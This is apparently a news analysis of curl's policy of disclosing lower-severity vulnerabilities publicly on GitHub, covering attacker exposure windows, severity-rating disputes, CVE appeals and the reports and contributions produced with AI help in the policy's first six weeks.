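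This argument is stronger for other projects than for curl. The curl team was already testing its LOW and MEDIUM fixes in the public code, so it has given up only the secrecy of the report and the discussion. That probably saves less work than Bressers describes.

### What attackers can see

The main risk is that attackers can read about a flaw before users can install a fixed version. Stenberg acknowledged that the policy gives attackers "a slightly longer window of opportunity" and called this unfortunate but unavoidable. He accepted it because he considered flaws rated below HIGH "not terrible".

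The window can last for weeks. On 24 October, Stenberg planned to open public drafts of thirteen advisories two days later, which would give attackers 44 days to read them before the release containing the fixes was due on 9 December. Previously, a skilled attacker could have studied curl's code changes and worked out which ones fixed vulnerabilities. Now attackers can use the tags to find those changes, and they may also get a reproducer for a new report before a fix exists.

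Several people also worried that someone might post a HIGH flaw on GitHub, thinking it was LOW. Stenberg replied that reporters almost never understate their findings, and that someone could always have posted a serious flaw in public by mistake. Both points are reasonable, but the curl team also rates flaws, usually lower than the reporter did. Reporters' tendency to exaggerate would not stop the team from wrongly telling someone to move a HIGH flaw from HackerOne to GitHub.

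Outside organisations sometimes disagree sharply with curl's severity ratings. In June curl fixed a flaw that could occur when a program used certain HTTP/2 options, reset the transfer and then ended it. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) described the options as extremely rare, and the team rated the flaw below HIGH. *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same flaw a critical score of 9.8 out of 10 on the CVSS scale.

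curl's rating is probably the more useful one, because a program that never uses those options isn't in danger. Still, many companies decide what to patch from the CVSS score. If a flaw with such a score sits in the open without a fix, they may press the team to hurry. Bressers expected this kind of pressure, especially from companies that need to pass an audit. He advised developers to remind them that open-source software comes "as is", without any promise of repairs. That answer is harder for the curl developers who sell support, since their contracts do promise secure releases.

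Bressers thought the question should be what helps developers, not whether public reports help attackers, who in his view are already doing well. For curl the two questions are hard to separate, because early disclosure puts its users at risk. Bressers did say that his predictions were speculation.

### Why the team can't just refuse LOW reports

Refusing every LOW-severity report would save the curl team far more work than moving those reports to GitHub. But reporters could appeal under the CVE system, and someone else would assign CVE numbers to the real vulnerabilities. The developers would probably then have less control over how each CVE describes the flaw.

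MITRE took more than four months to decide the appeal over hostnames that begin with a dot. Each time it asked for the curl team's reasons, the team sent almost the same answer with a link to the same public discussion. Stenberg sarcastically called this "a great system" in daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* (2026).

curl won because an attack needed such unlikely conditions. The team calls such cases "lower than LOW". So curl can refuse a CVE when it has a good argument that nobody is in real danger, but "we are too busy" is not an argument of that kind. This was also the only dispute in a period when curl published 57 CVEs. If the team turned down every LOW report, it could face many more.

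Even a flaw that affects hardly anyone can therefore require the full procedure. On 5 August, two days after the summer break ended, Stephan Zeisberg reported a use-after-free in libcurl's support for HTTP/2 server push, which lets a server send files the program hasn't asked for. The same week, Stenberg asked on Mastodon and curl's mailing list whether anyone used server push with libcurl, and nobody said yes. The developers plan to remove the feature in 2027. But the flaw was real, so it got a CVE, and curl published an advisory on 2 September.

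The team has instead made it harder for a flaw to be rated LOW, so that more of the far-fetched cases end up as "vuln:NONE". Stenberg wrote that he aims to decline more reports because the flaws don't hurt any users or existing applications. The rules allow this as long as the team can defend each decision. Declining more reports may lead to more appeals, though reporters can now object on GitHub first.

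### The first six weeks

By 14 November, curl had received more than 50 reports under the new policy, according to Stenberg. He didn't make clear whether that total included the 45 findings from Anthropic. If it did, very few had come from anyone else.

The number of confirmed vulnerabilities also grew slowly. Thirteen were waiting for the next release on 24 October, 18 on 14 November and 19 on 5 December. The team accepted five from Anthropic's batch, which matches the rise between the first two dates, so unless it withdrew some others, it confirmed none from other reporters in those three weeks. The stricter standard for LOW and the smaller number of reports probably both contributed to the slow growth.

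Outsiders appear to be helping. By 21 November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year. Only fourteen of them had made ten or more changes, and five of those were newcomers. Stenberg thought the public reports gave would-be contributors more places to start, and he had noticed volunteers submitting fixes for AI-found bugs.

The new policy doesn't account for all of this help, since Stenberg had already described a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests on 24 October, two days before the rules took effect. Some were so poor, and came with such long AI-written explanations, that the team limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg also now spends more of his week reviewing other people's changes. It is hard to say whether the team as a whole has less work, since nobody has published figures for the hours it spends.

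There is also little evidence about the main risk, that someone will use a flaw from the public tracker in an attack. Stenberg mentions no such attack in his letters of 14 and 21 November and 5 December. That is mildly reassuring, but six weeks is a short time, and the developers might never hear about one.

On 5 December, curl was four days from the first release prepared under the new policy. The developers had 19 CVEs to publish with it and 43 patches to add to older versions. Anthropic's scanner had just produced another 25 findings, all rated LOW, and Stenberg wrote that the team would not look at them until the release was out. If the team accepts the same share as in the first batch, it will count about three of them as vulnerabilities.
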